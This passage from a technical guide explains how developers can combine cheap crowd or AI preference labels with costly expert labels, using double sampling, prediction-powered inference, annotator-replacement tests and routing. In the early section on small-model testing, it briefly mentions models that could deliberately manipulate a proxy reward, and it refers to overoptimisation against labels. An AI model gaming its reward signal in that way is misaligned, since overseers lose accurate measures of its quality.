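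Such tests take a lot of human labour and computing. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human judgment, Chandna and colleagues used eight specialised processors for about three days per training run, and Metcalf and colleagues collected about 100,000 crowd judgments per task. Precise comparisons also require many answers. With 250 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference in approval is about nine percentage points, though judging both models on the same questions may narrow it. Reducing it to three points takes about 2,100 answers per model. If a doctor paid $130 an hour spent an hour on each answer, judging one model would cost around $280,000.

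Developers could save money by testing a small model first. Gao and colleagues found some support for this, as their chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount. But they compared only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

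## Collecting preference data with a mix of cheap and expensive labels

A developer can combine cheap and expensive labels. Collecting both kinds for some of the same items lets the developer measure the error in the cheap labels, correct for it in an average, and see where spending the rest of the money would help most.

### Correcting a cheap average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often doctors would prefer a new version of a medical chatbot to the old one. A doctor's comparison costs $20 (about nine minutes at $130 an hour), and a crowd worker's costs 50 cents. In double sampling, the developer buys cheap labels for N questions and expensive ones for a random n of them, then uses the questions with both labels to estimate how far the workers' average is from the doctors'. For example, workers might prefer the new version on 62% of all N questions. If they prefer it on 60% of the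 n shared questions and doctors prefer it on 54%, the workers are six points too favourable, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 6, or 56%.

This simple correction trusts the cheap labels fully apart from their average error. A better version trusts them only as far as they predict the expensive ones:

expensive average on shared items + b × (cheap average on all items − cheap average on shared items)

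The best value of b is the correlation ρ between the two labels, multiplied by the standard deviation of the expensive labels and divided by that of the cheap ones. If the standard deviations are about equal and ρ is 0.7, the estimate is 54 + 0.7 × 2, or 55.4%. Setting b to 1 gives the simple correction.

With the best b, and σ² for the variance of the expensive labels, the variance of the estimate is

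σ² × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N)

The first term comes from the part of the doctors' judgment that the workers' labels don't predict, so only more doctors' labels can reduce it. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

N/n = √((ρ² × cost of an expensive label) / ((1 − ρ²) × cost of a cheap label))

At a correlation of 0.7, this comes to 6.2 cheap labels for every expensive one. A $10,000 budget then buys about 433 labels from doctors and 2,680 from workers. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from 735 doctors' labels, whereas spending the whole budget on doctors would buy only 500.

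| Correlation | Expensive labels bought | Cheap labels bought | Equivalent number of expensive labels | Upper limit if cheap labels were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 468 | 1,280 | 521 | 595 |
| 0.7 | 433 | 2,680 | 735 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 377 | 4,920 | 1,496 | 2,632 |

A weak proxy adds almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.4, the gain is equivalent to 21 extra doctors' labels, and below about 0.31 the cheap labels are not worth buying at these prices. The simple correction, with b set to 1, would make the estimate worse at a correlation of 0.4. It would be only as precise as one from 415 doctors' labels, although the developer has paid for 468. The last column also shows that a lower price helps much less than a higher correlation, so even AI labels at less than a cent each don't change the calculation much.

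For choices between two answers, the first row may be the realistic one. If both groups choose each option half the time, a correlation of 0.7 means they agree on 85% of pairs, and 0.4 means 70%. OpenAI's labellers matched its researchers on 77% of summaries, which would be a correlation of 0.54. Anthropic's 63% would be 0.26, too low to justify buying cheap labels for this purpose. Averaging several workers' choices raises the correlation if their errors are mostly random, but also raises the price.

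Statisticians call a cheap measurement used in this way a control variate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers. Their cheap signals were automatic scores, such as the number of words an answer shares with a reference answer. They proved that no other unbiased method could do better with the same information, but their method reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%.

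Part of the problem was noise in the human judgments. When people rated the overall quality of a summary, disagreement between annotators contributed as much variance as real differences between summaries. With this noise ceiling, even a perfect automatic score could save only half the labels. Asking people to edit a summary instead of rating it cut the relative noise by about two thirds, but cost 40 cents a summary instead of 15. If savings are disappointing, the expensive labels are therefore worth checking as well as the cheap ones.

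*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned the same idea into a general method for estimating averages, medians and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid even if the cheap predictions are poor, as long as the items with expensive labels are representative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on six collections of machine translations. An AI judge alone gave narrow 95% intervals for the difference between two systems, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human labels, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human labels alone. With few human labels, though, the usual significance test can report false differences too often. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026)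 extends the method to several cheap judges with different prices.

A developer who already has cheap scores for every item can use them to choose which items humans label, instead of using them to correct the average afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three collections of human preferences, using scores from AI judges. They sorted the items into ten bands by score, took human labels from each band in proportion to its size, and averaged those labels. Sampling without the bands gave squared errors 7% to 62% higher. After banding, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 3.5%, because both steps use the same information. Banding is a sensible default because it is easier to explain and to get right. It requires graded scores, though, and if the cheap score is a single worker's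 choice between two answers, it can produce only two bands.

### Why a corrected average leaves the training labels wrong

In the chatbot example, double sampling shows that workers favour the new version six percentage points too often, but not which of their labels are wrong. Workers might have wrongly favoured the new version on 6% of questions and made no other mistakes, or they might have wrongly favoured it on 20% and the old one on 14%. The correction is the same in both cases, but a reward model trained on the labels would learn from 6% wrong labels in the first case and 34% in the second. Only the 433 pairs that doctors judged have better labels than before.

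Adding those 433 to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the other 2,247 pairs outnumber them and still carry whatever bias the workers share. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead correct the training loss, the number that measures how badly a model fits the labels and that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = loss on all cheap labels − (loss on the cheap labels of shared pairs − loss on the expensive labels of shared pairs)

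This is double sampling again, applied to the loss. When a change to the chatbot would fit the cheap labels better but the expensive ones worse, the term in brackets cancels some of the apparent benefit. The method also weights shared pairs differently if they came from a different chatbot than the rest.

To test the method, the researchers took preference pairs for writing positive film reviews, reversed 40% of the labels, and restored the original label for a fifth of the pairs. Direct preference optimisation on this mixture produced a model that beat its starting version 84% of the time. The corrected loss raised this to 93%, and training on all the original labels gave 96%. The gain is large, but the researchers reversed labels at random, and the original labels came from another AI model. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with scattered errors, which do the least damage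 in training. Its main attraction is that it should also correct errors that many workers share, but this needs a test with real crowd workers and experts. The method can only correct a bias that appears in the pairs labelled by both workers and experts, so a few hundred such pairs will not reveal a mistake that workers make only about one rare disease.

### Deciding whether a cheap labeller can replace an expensive one

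Sometimes a developer wants to stop buying expensive labels once a check has shown that the cheap ones are good enough. Measuring agreement between the two doesn't settle whether they are, because nobody knows in advance how much agreement would be enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the candidate labeler with the annotators it would replace. They designed the test for AI judges, but the calculation doesn't depend on the candidate being an AI model, so it also works for a crowd worker. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

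1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, check whether the candidate or the absent annotator agrees better with the remaining ones. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the candidate did at least as well, and the share on which the annotator did.
3. Test whether the candidate's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the candidate is.
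4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter significance threshold because there are several tests. The candidate passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three doctors and a crowd worker judge 100 pairs. The first round compares the worker and the first doctor on how well each agrees with the other two doctors. The worker agrees with them at least as well as the first doctor does on 82 pairs, and the first doctor agrees with them at least as well as the worker does on 88. The doctor is therefore six percentage points ahead, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. With an allowance of 20 points, the worker wins the round because six is about 2.6 standard errors below 20. With an allowance of 10 points, the worker would lose because the result would be inconclusive.

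Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2 when the candidate would replace experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. That makes sense on cost, but it makes the test most lenient where mistakes may be most serious. A developer who needs labels on drug doses would do better to set a smaller ε and pay for more items.

The original test needs annotators who have each labelled many of the same items, whereas preference projects often spread the work over hundreds of people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the candidate's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The candidate passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by more than 10%. When people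 hardly agree with one another, even a poor candidate can't lower agreement much, and in simulations random labels sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha, so a developer may first need clearer instructions or better labellers.

AI judges pass these tests about as often as they fail. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and nine of the datasets had at least one model that passed. The exception, a set of expert comparisons of chatbot conversations, was the closest to preference labelling but was also small. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, some of them from 2026, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed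 on 16 datasets. The task mattered as much as the model, since every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments. About 100 items were usually enough for the models that passed. On photographs with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

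A pass shows that the candidate agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another. If the candidate and the annotators both prefer long answers, that shared preference helps the candidate pass. The annotators in the test should therefore be people who have checked the answers against sources. Testing hurried workers against a second group of hurried workers would mostly show that one group can replace the other.

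### Sending hard items to better labellers

A cheap labeller who fails the test may still be good enough for the easy items. For a developer who only wants an average, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) prove in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* that the chance of buying an expensive label should be proportional to the square root of the cheap label's expected squared error, up to a point where the developer always buys one. If workers choose wrongly on 4% of everyday questions and 25% of medical ones, medical questions should go to an expert 2.5 times as often (√0.25/√0.04). To average the results, the developer divides each correction (the expert's label minus the worker's) by that question's chance of going to an expert, so that the extra medical questions don't distort the average.

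Following the rule requires knowing where the cheap labels are likely to be wrong, and a cheap judge's confidence can be a poor guide to that. In one case from Liu and colleagues, an automatic scorer rated a group of answers as almost certain to be supported by their cited sources, but people found support for only 77% of them. Allocating human labels by the scorer's uncertainty cut the number of labels for that group from 25 to five, and the squared error of the final estimate rose by 72%.

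For training data, the aim is to replace the labels that are wrong. Hybrid preference routing, a method from Miranda and colleagues, predicts how good a reward model would be after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses these predictions to decide which pairs people should label. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Miranda and colleagues tested the method on reward models and on picking the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit carries over to training a chatbot.

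In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots. They used GPT-4o to label every pair of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. They then measured how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with each label, since a label that conflicts with the general pattern is more likely to be a mistake. The method automatically reverses the labels that conflict most and sends the next group to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each counted several times, together with the AI labels that fit the pattern well, and repeats the process.

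Human labels for 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, 7% of the human labels raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. When the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, the gains were about 16 times smaller on the dialogues and about 5 times smaller on the summaries. The researchers then trained chatbots on each kind of label, and an AI judge compared their answers with those of the starting model.

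| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI labels, plus human labels on routed pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Five rounds of human labelling on well-chosen pairs raised accuracy by only about one point when Xu and colleagues counted each human label once and kept the doubtful AI labels. A few hundred good labels evidently have little effect among thousands of bad ones unless the developer gives the good ones more weight or removes some of the bad ones.

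The accuracy figures are probably higher than a developer would get with ordinary preference data. At Anthropic's agreement rate of 63%, each judge would be right about 75% of the time if errors were independent. No reward model could match such labels on 90% of pairs. The labels in this experiment must have been much more consistent, which makes mistakes easier to find.

Routing also misses biases that the cheap labellers share, and these matter more than noise. It finds labels that conflict with the pattern in the cheap labels, but a shared bias is part of that pattern. If crowd workers consistently prefer a confident tone, the reward model will learn to score that tone higher, agree strongly with those labels, and never send them to a doctor. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the labels that the reward model is surest about, but these make up less than 0.1% of the pairs. A developer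 should spend a larger share of the budget for expensive labels on randomly chosen pairs. These are also the only pairs that give an unbiased estimate of the agreement rate without reweighting, since routed pairs are harder than average.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used the same approach on a large scale. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, spending between 10 seconds and five minutes on each pair. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods guided by their labels then selected and corrected many millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The largest gains came in the automatic stage, so the human labels seem to have been most useful as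 a guide for cleaning the cheap ones.

### A protocol for checking a cheap label

The following steps put these methods in the order in which a developer would need them.

1. **State the use.** A correction that is good enough for comparing two models does nothing for decisions about single answers or for training labels. Training also needs a trial run that experts judge.

2. **Sample the items that matter.** The pairs should be as close in quality, and as varied in style, as the ones the developer will train on or compare, because agreement is usually higher on easy pairs. Rare but serious errors need a sample of their own. If 3% of answers contain a dangerous mistake, 400 random answers will include about 12, and a cheap label that catches nine of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 43% to 95%.

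3. **Get the expensive labels independently.** Experts should not see the cheap label first, and they need time and access to sources, or they may repeat the crowd's mistakes.

4. **Size the check.** If the two labels agree on 75% of 400 random items, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many items. The 433 doctors' labels in the double-sampling example are enough for this check, so it need not add to the bill.

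5. **Report results by type of item.** A cheap label that is right on 90% of everyday questions and 50% of medical ones looks respectable on average if medical questions are rare. Results by type also show which items to route to experts. With 100 items of each type, the margin of error is about eight points, which is enough to detect a gap of this size but not a subtle one.

6. **Repeat some items.** A second expert's verdict on 100 or so of the items gives the noise ceiling, without which an agreement of 75% is hard to interpret. The developer should also show some pairs to the same cheap labellers again before filtering anyone out, to avoid mistaking a stable opinion for carelessness.

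7. **Recheck when the model changes.** A newly trained model writes different answers, and if it trained on the cheap label, overoptimisation may have pushed it towards those that the label gets wrong. A fresh random sample of the new model's answers, judged by the same experts under the same instructions, shows whether the old agreement figure and the old correction still hold.
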